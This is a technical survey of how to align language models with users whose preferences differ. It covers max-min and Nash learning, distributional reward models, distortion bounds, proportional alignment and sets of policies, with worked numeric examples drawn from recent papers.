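The algorithm has to compare rewards between groups to find the worst-off one. Users' choices between responses don't provide enough information for this, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of its choices. Suppose the fitted rewards equal the satisfactions in the example, except that group 2's are all higher by 1. The labels would be the same, but group 2 would get 1 even from its least favourite reply. The max-min policy would then always give A, because group 2 could never be worse off than group 1.

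Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, correct for this by subtracting from each group's reward the best value that a policy made for that group alone could reach, drift penalty included. Every group's own policy then scores 0, and a shared policy is judged by how far it falls short of each. They prove that the max-min policy now has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_u \pi_u(y \mid x)^{\lambda_u}$$

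Here $\pi_u$ is the policy trained for group $u$, and the weights $\lambda_u$ sum to 1. A developer can train the groups' policies separately and then search only for the weights, which avoids the max-min training that Wang and colleagues describe as costly and unstable.

Multiplying policies is different from switching between them at random. In the example, the weights are equal by symmetry. If the starting model gives the four replies equal probability and the penalty for drifting from it is 0.1, the combined policy gives C 57% of the time when $c$ is 0.6, and A and B 21% each. When $c$ is 0.3, A and B get 46% each and C gets only 6%. So the combined policy responds to how much people like the compromise, provided the reward models have captured it.

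Shirali and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from the arbitrary constant. They consider rules that combine the groups' rewards for one response into a single number, and require each rule to rank the responses the same way for every set of group rewards that fits the data. Under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards meets this requirement, which rules out taking the minimum. (The theorem doesn't cover the correction by Wang and colleagues, which uses each group's rewards for all the responses at once.) Weighting every person equally gives the average reward, which Shirali and colleagues treat as the natural target, though they grant that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

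### What it takes to learn the average

Anonymous comparisons do not determine the average reward, so Shirali and colleagues ask how much information about annotators a developer would need. Knowing which two labels came from the same person already helps. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 annotators chose the warm reply. If they all share the same mild preference for warmth and the split is due to noise, a randomly chosen annotator who judges the pair twice has a 53% chance of choosing warm both times. If 73 of them always want warmth and the others never do, the chance is 73%. The excess over 53% shows how much the annotators' preferences differ.

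The team adds this variance as a correction to DPO. They tested it in a simulation with three types of user and 40 possible responses to each prompt. Ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle, between the types, while the corrected version favoured those on either side, where the average reward was highest.

The correction is only approximate. An exact method exists if one person of every type labels every pair, and it works in a surprising way, by keeping only the pairs on which all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone chooses $y_2$ rather than everyone choosing $y_1$ are

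$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)}=e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

where $\Delta_u$ is type $u$'s reward for $y_2$ minus its reward for $y_1$. The unanimous labels therefore reveal the sum of the gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average.

The earlier population, whose pooled labels split 50 to 50 despite an average gap of −0.41, can be treated as three types with gaps of 1, 1 and −3.23. When all three types agree, $y_1$ correctly wins 77% of the time. But they agree on only 9% of occasions, so the method discards the other 91% of the data.

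A better loss function cannot fix this. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the right answer with unlimited data must ignore every sample with disagreement. The theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give them. A direct method of this kind therefore cannot be both consistent and data-efficient. A developer can avoid this trade-off by fitting a separate reward model for each type, averaging the models, and relabeling the data with the result, but this requires training and storing all of them.

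They also tried the exact method on Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The trained policy's ranking agreed with the true average reward in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO. For reward models, the figures were 93.9% and 89.6%. These results don't account for the method's main cost. The team drew new labels for each pair until the three types agreed, and a real project would have to pay for all the discarded labels.

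### A spread of rewards for each response

Distributional preference learning, the method by which Siththaranjan and colleagues give each response a range of rewards, works with anonymous labels. In one version the range is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the chance that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

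where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of evenly spaced rewards. Both learn by maximum likelihood, as an ordinary reward model does.

The extra freedom helps in the four-reply example, where no single list of rewards fits the data. Suppose A and B have very wide reward ranges, while C and D have very narrow ones, with C slightly above D. C then beats D almost every time, and every other comparison is close to 50 to 50, which matches the labels.

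Siththaranjan and colleagues also use the ranges to measure hidden context, by calculating the share of total variation in reward that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread within each response. On Anthropic's dataset, the version that models reward as a normal distribution gave 0.89 for the helpfulness labels alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels alone, but only 0.53 for the two mixed together. The drop indicates that annotators were applying different standards, even though the model wasn't told this.

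To train one policy from a range of possible rewards, a developer can score each response by a low quantile, such as the value its reward has a 99% chance of exceeding. The policy then avoids responses that some people may strongly dislike. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' tests, a reward model scored this way ranked harmful answers to jailbreak prompts above harmless ones less often.

In the example, the cautious policy always gives C because A and B have long lower tails. C is the better choice when $c$ is 0.6, but when $c$ is 0.3 a coin toss between A and B is better. The method can't account for this because it scores one response at a time. The model also treats the rewards of different responses as separate draws, so it doesn't capture the fact that the people who like A are the ones who dislike B. A developer can use the model to detect that users are divided, but not to serve either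 side.

### Choosing a policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback replaces the reward function with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. This lets it represent majority preferences that form a cycle. Suppose three groups rank three replies as follows.

| Share of annotators | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
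| 40% | X, Y, Z |
| 35% | Y, Z, X |
| 25% | Z, X, Y |

Suppose 65% of people prefer response X to Y, 75% prefer Y to Z, and 60% prefer Z to X. An ordinary reward model ranks Y first, with 1.10 expected wins against the other two, compared with 1.05 for X and 0.85 for Z. A policy trained hard on that reward always gives Y, although 65% of people would rather have X.

Nash learning treats the choice as a game. Two players each pick a reply, and a player's payoff is the share of people who prefer that player's reply minus the share who prefer the opponent's. Every reply loses to another, as in rock, paper, scissors, so the best strategy is to pick at random. Suppose a player picks X, Y and Z with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$. To break even against an opponent who always plays X, the player needs $0.2z = 0.3y$, because Z beats X by 20 points and Y loses to X by 30. Breaking even against Y requires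 $0.3x = 0.5z$. The solution is to play X 50% of the time, Y 20% and Z 30%. No other strategy beats this one on average. Voting theorists call this a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn. With language models, developers approach the equilibrium by training a policy against versions of itself, with a drift penalty on both players.

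The method handles cycles well, but it does little to protect a minority. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, the maximal lottery always gives that response. In the four-reply example, group 1 gets A every time once it has 51% of the annotators, whereas an ordinary reward model would rank C first until group 1's share passed two-thirds. If the groups are equal in size, every mixture of A, B and C is a maximal lottery, including always giving A.

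### How much average satisfaction a method can lose

The best argument for Nash learning is about average satisfaction across all users. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best possible policy's average satisfaction to that of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that average satisfaction may be only a third of what was possible. In their model, satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and each person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma\big(k(u(y_1)-u(y_2))\big)$, where $u$ is that person's satisfaction and a larger $k$ means more consistent choices.

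Some loss is unavoidable. Let $k$ be 5, and suppose that 2.5% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from one special response and nothing from any other. The remaining 97.5% get nothing from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. Every comparison splits 50 to 50, because the few people who feel strongly balance the many who barely care. Average satisfaction is about 0.025 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. No method can tell from these labels which response is special, so with many responses to choose from, average satisfaction is about 2.5 times lower than it could be.

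In general, the loss depends on how strongly the logistic curve compresses large gaps. The ratio of its steepest slope, where two responses are nearly equal, to its average slope over the whole range is

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves this distortion, and that no method can guarantee a lower one if each person gives one label. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with any policy that stays equally close to the starting model. This includes the policy with the highest average satisfaction, so the Nash policy's own average can be lower by at most a factor equal to the ratio of the slopes. For ordinary RLHF without a limit on drift, they prove that distortion is at most the square of that ratio. They also show that when $k$ is large, its distortion is at least about $k$, which is twice that of Nash learning.

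| Consistency $k$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for ordinary RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Limiting how far the policy can drift from the starting model doesn't change the figures for Nash learning, but it can make ordinary RLHF do far worse. Suppose $k$ is 10 and nearly everyone gets 1 from response R, 0.1 from S and nothing from T, while two people in 10,000 get 1 from T and nothing from the others. Nearly all the comparisons in the data include R, and S and T lose almost all of them. But the few people who prefer T give it slightly more wins than S, so T gets a higher reward. This does no harm if the policy can give R. But if the starting model almost never produces R and the policy has to stay close to it, the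 choice is between S and T. RLHF trains it to give T, and average satisfaction is 500 times lower than with S.

This construction needs comparison data that look very different from the starting model's own responses. Developers often collect comparisons of those responses, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether such extreme losses can happen in that case. Milder sensitivity to the choice of comparisons seems common. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from Pew Research Center surveys and varied how often each answer option appeared as the alternative. This could change the Borda order of the answers for 306 of 1,519 questions, and the top answer for 136 of them.

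Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Nash learning's guarantee for a population does not extend to groups within it, so a good average can hide a badly served group. They simulated comparisons from 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees and studied six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They measured each group's distortion by comparing its ratings under a policy with the best that any single mix of coffees could have achieved for it. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.12 under an untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often. Nash learning raised satisfaction for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. A policy that adjusted the mix to each person's groups reduced the worst-served group's average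 distortion to 1.08.

### Giving each favourite its share

If 50.1% of people prefer one of two responses, ordinary RLHF and Nash learning both train the policy to give that response every time, unless training limits how far the policy can drift from its starting point. If a few people change their minds, the policy switches entirely to the other response. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that a policy should give each response about as often as people rank it first. Their condition, population-proportional alignment, requires the probability of each response, divided by the share of people who rank it first, to be at least some positive number $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 1 means exact proportionality.

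Anonymous comparisons do not reveal people's favourites, so no method can always achieve this. In the four-reply example, suppose instead that half the annotators rank the replies A, B, C, D and the other half rank them C, D, B, A. Everyone still prefers C to D and every other pair splits evenly, as before, but now half the annotators like C best and nobody likes B best.

The data do put an upper limit on the share of people who like a response best. Those people prefer it in every comparison, so their share cannot exceed its lowest win rate against any rival. Kim and colleagues give each response a probability in proportion to that lowest rate. In the example, A, B and C each have a lowest rate of 50% and D has 0%, so the policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each. When group 1 grows to 60%, A rises to 43% and B and C fall to 29% each. The policy shifts gradually, whereas Nash learning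 would jump to A. A group with share $w$ also cannot push its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting its preferences.

Proportionality conflicts with majority rule. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, majority rule gives that response a probability of 1, so other people's favourites are never chosen. Kim and colleagues added a setting that shifts gradually between the two principles, and measured the trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The proportional rule reached an $\alpha$ of 0.49, and people preferred its recommendations to random ones 60% of the time. Ordinary RLHF and Nash learning had an $\alpha$ of 0, but people preferred their recommendations to random ones 78% and 77% of the time.

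Results with a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, were less clear. On invented questions about favourite colours, the proportional rule reached an $\alpha$ of only 0.09, meaning at least one colour came up less than a tenth as often as its share of supporters warranted. DPO scored 0. On more realistic prompts, with groups that differed over style, the proportional rule reached 0.50 and DPO 0.38, and their win rates were nearly equal. These last figures are noisier because another model guessed which group each response suited.

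### The most that one policy can guarantee

In the four-reply example, the proportional policy gives each person an average satisfaction of $(1+c)/3$, which is 0.53 when $c$ is 0.6 and 0.43 when $c$ is 0.3. A shared policy can do better than that, but only up to a limit. Let a policy give A, B, C and D with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$, $p_C$ and $p_D$. Group 1 gets $p_A + c\,p_C + 0.2\,p_D$ and group 2 gets $p_B + c\,p_C + 0.2\,p_D$. With groups of equal size, the population's average is

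$$0.5\,(p_A+p_B)+c\,p_C+0.2\,p_D$$

This is a weighted average of 0.5, $c$ and 0.2, so it cannot exceed the larger of $c$ and 0.5. The worse-off group cannot get more than the average, so no single policy can guarantee both groups more than that limit, even if the developer knows everyone's satisfaction exactly. Always giving C guarantees both groups $c$, and tossing a coin between A and B guarantees them 0.5.

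Brodkey and colleagues give the simplest case of this. Two types of user are equally common, and each of two responses completely satisfies a different type and doesn't satisfy the other at all. Every fixed policy then has an average satisfaction of 0.5, while a system that recognises the types and answers accordingly reaches 1. Likewise, if the panicking speakers are served by one policy that always answers warmly and another that always answers bluntly, and each user gets the right one, both groups have a satisfaction of 1, whatever the value of $c$.

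## What should a set of policies contain, and how large must it be?

Two policies are enough for the panicking speakers because there are only two groups and the developer knows what each one wants. When the developer does not know how many groups there are, what the set should contain depends on how people will use it.

Suppose again that 73% of users always want the warm reply and 27% always want the blunt one. If users pick a policy themselves, the set needs one warm policy and one blunt policy, whatever the groups' sizes. The goal is coverage, meaning that the set contains an optimal policy for every group.

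If the system picks a policy at random for each request, the proportions do matter. A set in which 73% of the policies prefer the warm reply is pairwise calibrated, because 73% of the annotators prefer it too. With random picking, the larger group gets the reply they prefer 73% of the time and the smaller group 27% of the time, so 61% of all requests get the preferred reply. A single policy that always answers warmly raises that to 73%, but the smaller group never gets the reply they prefer.

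Two other common goals are Pareto-optimality and proportional representation. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no alternative satisfies one preference better without satisfying another worse. Proportional representation gives every sufficiently large bloc of annotators a number of places in the set that reflects its size.

### Covering every group, or nearly

Exact coverage can require an enormous set of policies. A group consists of people who rank the outputs the same way, so 20 prompts with two replies each allow more than a million groups. In practice, a developer has to accept policies that are only nearly optimal or a set that covers most people but not everyone.

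Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) take the first approach in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*. They assume the developer already has several reward functions, such as one for warmth and one for brevity, and that each person's reward is a weighted average of them. They aim to build a portfolio, a set of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every possible weighting.

A geometric example shows why a few policies can be enough. Suppose a policy can reach any combination of warmth and brevity on a quarter circle, from (1, 0) through (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 1). A person's weights point in some direction between the two axes. A policy aimed $\theta$ degrees away from that direction gives the person $\cos\theta$ of their best possible reward, and the cosine stays close to 1 for small angles. One policy in the middle is at most 45 degrees off, so it gives everyone at least 71% of their best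 possible reward. Two well-placed policies raise that minimum to 92%, and four raise it to 98%.

More reward functions make the problem much harder. For $d$ of them, Kim, Moondra and colleagues prove that their algorithm, PALM, needs at most

$$d\left(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

policies. Here $\mu$ sets the relative error and $\alpha$ sets how finely the algorithm distinguishes very small weights. With $\mu = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, each person's best policy in the set may fall short of the optimum by up to 20% plus a fixed amount. The bound is then 557 policies for two reward functions and about 232,000 for three. These are worst-case figures, and PALM removes redundant policies, so actual portfolios can be far smaller. The exponent is still a warning against trying to cover dozens of qualities at once.

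The assumption about weights matters more than the bound. If a user dislikes being told to get some sleep and none of the reward functions measures that, no weighting can express the user's preference, and the portfolio may not contain a policy that suits them.

Ge, Lanier and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Policy Committees for Effective Personalization in MDPs with Diverse Tasks*, instead study agents that face many different tasks. They look for a committee of policies in which at least a share $1-\delta$ of tasks has a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. In their example, five tasks require an agent to move at speeds of 10, 12, 20, 22 and 100, and a policy succeeds if it comes within 1 of the target. Two policies with speeds of 11 and 21 succeed on four of the five tasks. Ordinary clustering, which tries to keep every task close to its cluster's average, would put the task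 at 100 in one cluster and the rest in the other. The other four average 16, which is not within 1 of any of their targets, so the two policies would succeed only on the task at 100.

Leaving the outlier uncovered makes the committee much better on average. But if the tasks are people, the outlier is someone with unusual preferences, whom a single pooled policy is also likely to serve badly. Choosing whom to cover is also computationally hard. Ge, Lanier and colleagues represent each task as a list of numbers and prove that no efficient algorithm can come close to finding the one point that covers the most tasks when the lists can be long, unless P = NP. For short lists, they give an algorithm with a guarantee.

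### Why the set needs whole policies

Recording a spread of rewards for each response, as distributional preference learning does, cannot fully replace a set of policies. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues explain what is lost with an example about trajectories, which are sequences of states that an agent passes through. Suppose two groups of equal size assign the following values to three states, A, B and C.

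| | A | B | C | A then B | B then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Going from A to B gives everything to group 1 and nothing to group 2, while going from B to C treats the groups equally. A model that keeps a separate distribution of values for each state cannot distinguish these trajectories, because it records only that each state is worth 1 to half the population and 0 to the other half. If it adds the values of two states as though they were unrelated, it predicts for both trajectories that a quarter of people get a total of 2, half get 1 and a quarter get 0.

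The missing information is that the same people like A and B. A set of complete reward functions, one for each row of the table, keeps this information. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues built their method, Pareto optimal preference learning (POPL), around such sets. They grant that a separate spread is enough to judge the risk of a single response on its own, the usual setting for language models. But most users ask more than one question and bring the same tastes to each.

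### Why Pareto-optimality is not enough

POPL treats every recorded preference as a separate objective. A policy passes a preference if it makes the preferred output more probable than the other. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy passes all the same preferences and at least one more. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, without noise, each group's optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, so restricting the search to Pareto-optimal policies will not exclude any group's optimal policy.

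The proof assumes that a group's best policy passes all of the group's own preferences and fails only those that conflict with them. A policy that did better would have to pass one of the conflicting preferences, and would then fail one of the group's. The proof also requires the group to have labeled every pair where others disagree with it. Otherwise, another policy could pass all of the group's recorded labels and some of another group's as well, and so displace the policy the group wants.

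The converse of the theorem is false, and this is a serious limitation. Suppose two prompts each have a warm and a blunt reply. Group 1 wants the warm reply to both prompts, and group 2 wants the blunt reply to both. There are four policies that always give the same reply to the same prompt.

| Reply to prompt 1 | Reply to prompt 2 | Prompts on which group 1 is satisfied | Prompts on which group 2 is satisfied |
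|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Warm | 2 | 0 |
| Warm | Blunt | 1 | 1 |
| Blunt | Warm | 1 | 1 |
| Blunt | Blunt | 0 | 2 |

All four are Pareto-optimal, because a policy can pass a preference it currently fails only by switching its reply to that prompt, and it then starts failing the opposite preference. But only the first and last are policies that either group wants. With ten prompts there are 1,024 such policies, all Pareto-optimal, and still only two that a group wants. The other 1,022 are compromises that may be useful as a shared policy, but a set made up only of compromises covers neither group.

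Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which a policy is Pareto-optimal relative to a set only if it passes some preference that no other member passes. This definition does not help here. None of the four policies qualifies relative to the full set, because two policies pass each preference. The theorem therefore requires the ordinary definition, which its proof uses. In a set of just the two mixed policies, both qualify, although neither suits anyone.

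### Matching the annotators' shares

Pairwise calibration adds information that Pareto-optimality ignores, namely how many people hold each preference. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, give each reward function in the set a weight, with the weights summing to 1. For a prompt $x$ and two responses, let $p^\star$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y_1$ and $\hat p$ the total weight of the reward functions that do. The set is $\varepsilon$-pairwise calibrated if

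$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(\hat p(x,y_1,y_2)-p^\star(x,y_1,y_2)\big)^2\right]\le\varepsilon$$

where the average runs over random prompts and pairs of responses from the starting model. If 73% of annotators prefer the warm reply, a single reward function that favours it has $\hat p = 1$ and a squared error of $0.27^2$, or 0.073.

About $1/(4\varepsilon)$ reward functions are enough to keep the average squared error at or below $\varepsilon$, however many annotators or prompts there are. If we pick $k$ annotators at random and give their true reward functions equal weights, the share of the set that prefers $y_1$ on any pair is like the result of a poll of $k$ people. Its average squared error is $p^\star(1-p^\star)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Since this bound holds on average across random sets, at least one set meets it when its error is averaged over pairs. With 25 reward functions the typical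 error is at most 10 percentage points, and with 100 it is at most 5.

This proof shows that a good set exists, but it can't be used to find one because nobody has the annotators' true reward functions. It also assumes that each annotator has fixed preferences that some reward function can express exactly.

For one prompt with $m$ responses, a perfectly calibrated set never needs more than $m(m-1)/2+1$ reward functions, which is 46 for ten responses. But Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that finding such a set is NP-hard, even when the exact share of annotators on each side of every pair is known. The problem is hard because many tables of shares are impossible. For example, no population could unanimously prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and subtler conflicts are much harder to detect. This hardness matters little in practice, because annotators' shares are only estimates and a small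 error is good enough.

Because the definition uses an average, a set of policies can meet it while leaving out whole groups. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the population and disagrees with everybody else about every pair. A set that leaves out this group has a squared error of $0.1^2 = 0.01$, so it meets the same standard as the set of 25 above. A set could leave out an even larger group and still meet the standard if that group disagreed on only a few topics.

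Even perfect calibration does not guarantee coverage. Suppose the groups in the example with two prompts are the same size, so every pair splits 50 to 50. A set with one warm policy and one blunt policy is perfectly calibrated, but so is a set with the two mixed policies, which gives nobody the policy they want. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many populations can produce the same shares when labels are anonymous. They aim for any calibrated set and do not try to recover the real groups. They add that pairwise comparisons do not reveal people's favourites, and that learning these requires annotators to rank several responses or pick the best one.

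### Removing extreme members

A calibrated set may include reward functions that most people would find objectionable. To measure this, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues use the disagreement rate, the chance that a reward function and a random annotator disagree about a random pair. They call a reward function an outlier if its rate exceeds $\beta$ times the lowest rate that any reward function could achieve, plus $(\beta+1)\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. They prove that outliers have a total weight of at most $1/(\beta-1)$, and that a developer can remove them and still have a set with a calibration error of at most

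$$\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\beta-1}\right)^2$$

The developer needs only the set itself to do this, with no further labels.

This is less reassuring when annotators are more divided. In the four preference datasets that Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues used, an average of 63% to 84% of annotators sided with the majority. Even at 84%, the best reward function disagrees with a random annotator 16% of the time. For a perfectly calibrated set with $\beta = 5$, the theorem then applies only to reward functions that disagree with a random annotator more than 80% of the time, and it allows the typical error to rise from 0 to 25 percentage points. Lowering $\beta$ to 3 reduces the cut-off to 48% but allows an error of 50 points. Removing outliers may add much less error in practice, but the guarantee is weak for the divided populations that most need a set. A developer also has to decide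 whether an outlier is dangerous or just belongs to a small minority, since the disagreement rate does not distinguish the two.

### Showing several answers

A single policy can replace a set if its answers vary enough and users can see several and pick one. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) compare $k$ answers with a single answer from a rival system. The $k$ answers win if a random user likes one of them at least as much as the rival's answer. They prove that for every $k$ there is a policy whose $k$ independent answers win at least $k/(k+1)$ of the time against any rival, and that no method can guarantee more in general.

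The proof uses a game with $k+1$ players. Each player gives one answer and wins if a random user prefers it to all the others. Cai and Zheng show that this game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy. By symmetry, each player then wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time. No player can gain by switching policies, so a rival who faces $k$ answers from the equilibrium policy also wins at most $1/(k+1)$ of the time, and the $k$ answers win the rest.

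To see why no method can do better, suppose there are very many possible answers and every ranking of them is equally common among users. Whichever $k$ answers the system shows, the rival can almost always pick a different one. A user is then equally likely to prefer any of these $k+1$ answers, so the rival wins $1/(k+1)$ of the time.

The guarantee also limits how often the system can leave out a popular favourite. If a share $s$ of users have the same favourite answer, those users will prefer a rival that always gives it whenever it is missing from the $k$ answers. The chance that it is missing can therefore be at most $1/((k+1)s)$.

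| Answers shown ($k$) | Guaranteed win rate | Minimum chance of showing a favourite shared by half of users | Same, for a fifth of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 9 | 90% | 80% | 50% |

Nash learning achieves the 50% in the first row, but extra samples may not raise it. If 60% of users want the warm reply and 40% want the blunt one, the Nash policy always answers warmly. Nine samples are then nine warm replies, and 40% of users still prefer a rival that answers bluntly. If the majority is only just over half, the Nash policy's win rate against that rival stays just over half for any number of samples. The equilibrium policy for two answers makes each one warm 55% of the time, so 30% of users see two warm replies, 20% see two blunt ones, and the rest see one of each. It wins 88% of the time against a rival that is always warm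 or one that is always blunt. The equilibrium policy for nine answers wins 99.9% of the time.

The policy has to be made for the number of answers users will see. Cai and Zheng prove that a policy with the guarantee for $k$ answers wins at least $\ell/(k+1)$ of the time when it shows a smaller number $\ell$. A policy made for nine answers therefore guarantees only 40% when it shows four, half of what a policy made for four guarantees. Showing more than $k$ answers leaves the guarantee at $k/(k+1)$. If the rival also shows several answers, a system with a suitable policy can be sure of winning at least half the time by showing twice as many. Showing the same number is enough if the rival's answers are independent draws from a single policy.

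These results assume that the user, or software acting for the user, picks the right answer from those on offer. Cai and Zheng point out that users may not want to read a long list and that automatic selection makes mistakes. Their results are theoretical, with no tests on language models. A set of policies can also win a comparison even if the user dislikes all the answers on both sides.

Independent samples have an advantage over a fixed list, because a rival can't be chosen to exploit the gaps in a list that keeps changing. Voting theorists have studied fixed lists as Condorcet winning sets, where no outsider is preferred to every member of the set by a majority of voters. *Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (2024) proved that such a set of six candidates always exists, and *A few good choices* (2025) reduced the number to five. The second paper also shows that a fixed list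 of $k$ candidates cannot in general keep the share of voters who prefer some outsider below $2/(k+1)$. A random list can limit the share to $1/(k+1)$, but only on average over many draws.

### Representing blocs in proportion

Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask how to summarise $n$ people's rankings with a smaller number $k$ of rankings, each of which could then serve as the basis for a reward function. Proportionality suggests that every $n/k$ people should get one of the $k$ places, so a bloc of $t \cdot n/k$ people should get $t$ of them. They consider three versions of this idea:

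- Positional proportionality concerns single responses. If at least $t \cdot n/k$ people put a response among their top $\ell$, at least $t$ of the output rankings must do so too.
- Pairwise proportionality concerns comparisons. If at least $t \cdot n/k$ people prefer one response to another, at least $t$ of the output rankings must agree.
- Proportionality for solid coalitions concerns people who have the same top responses. If at least $t \cdot n/k$ people rank a certain set of responses above all others, in whatever order, at least $t$ of the output rankings must put that same set on top.

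An example shows how they differ. Suppose four people rank three responses. Two rank them X, Y, Z, one ranks them Y, Z, X, and one ranks them Z, X, Y. We want to summarise these four rankings in two. Any two people make up half the group, so if they agree on something, they deserve one of the two summary rankings.

| Output rankings | Positional | Pairwise | Solid coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Z, Y and Z, Y, X | Yes | No | No |
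| Y, X, Z and Z, X, Y | No | Yes | No |
| X, Y, Z and Y, X, Z | No | No | Yes |
| X, Y, Z and Z, X, Y | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row would be a poor basis for a set of policies. Half the people like X best, but neither ranking has X on top, so neither policy would produce it.

Halpern, Liu and colleagues prove that summaries with positional proportionality and summaries with proportionality for solid coalitions always exist, and that efficient algorithms can find both kinds. Pairwise proportionality can be impossible for a summary of any $k \geq 2$ rankings if there are at least $k+2$ people. Their counterexample for four people and two rankings uses 24 responses. A computer search found that a summary with pairwise proportionality always exists for this case with up to seven responses, so failures may be rare in practice.

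Pairwise proportionality is close to pairwise calibration, but it sets a minimum for every pair, while calibration allows errors on some pairs as long as the average error is small. This difference explains why their results look so different.

The impossibility disappears when opinions have a simple structure. For example, suppose the responses lie on a line, such as from shortest to longest, and each person has an ideal length and likes responses less the further they are from it on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and with them a summary that meets all three conditions always exists. In another case, the people can be ordered so that, for every pair of responses, opinion switches at most once along the order. Then $k$ of their own rankings can meet the pairwise and solid-coalition conditions together.

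Without such structure, choosing $k$ real people to represent the rest can fail. Halpern, Liu and colleagues give an example in which no selection from the original rankings meets any of the three conditions, so a developer may need to construct rankings that nobody holds.

The solid coalitions condition comes closest to coverage. On a single prompt, any bloc of at least $n/k$ people with the same favourite gets an output ranking with that favourite on top, and a policy strongly optimized for that ranking would give them their favourite. But the rest of the ranking may not match theirs. In the example above, the rankings X, Z, Y and Y, X, Z also satisfy the condition, because one has X on top and the other has X and Y as its top two, but neither is the ranking that half of the people share.

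### Covering principles instead of people

Sometimes only one policy can be in force, as when a health organisation decides whom its staff should call. A set can still help by showing the decision-maker what different ideas of fairness would lead to. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, build portfolios for this purpose. They measure a policy that gives rewards $x_1,\dots,x_N$ to $N$ people or groups by the generalised mean

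$$\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low rewards count for more. At $p = 0$ the formula is the geometric mean, and as $p$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the reward of the worst-off person.

Suppose three policies are available to serve two people:

| Policy | Person 1 | Person 2 | Average | Geometric mean | Worst-off |
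|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.1 |

P is best for values of $p$ from 1 down to a little below 0, and Q is best below that. A portfolio of P and Q therefore contains the best policy for every value of $p$. It leaves out R, the best policy for person 2, because R is not best for any of these values of $p$.

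For every $p$ up to 1, the portfolio is guaranteed to contain a policy that achieves at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best possible score. The number of policies needed grows in proportion to $\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. This is much smaller than the exponential bound for weighted rewards because the portfolio has to cover only one number, $p$. If $\kappa$ is 10, the expression is 3.3 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 22 for $\alpha = 0.9$, before multiplying by a constant.

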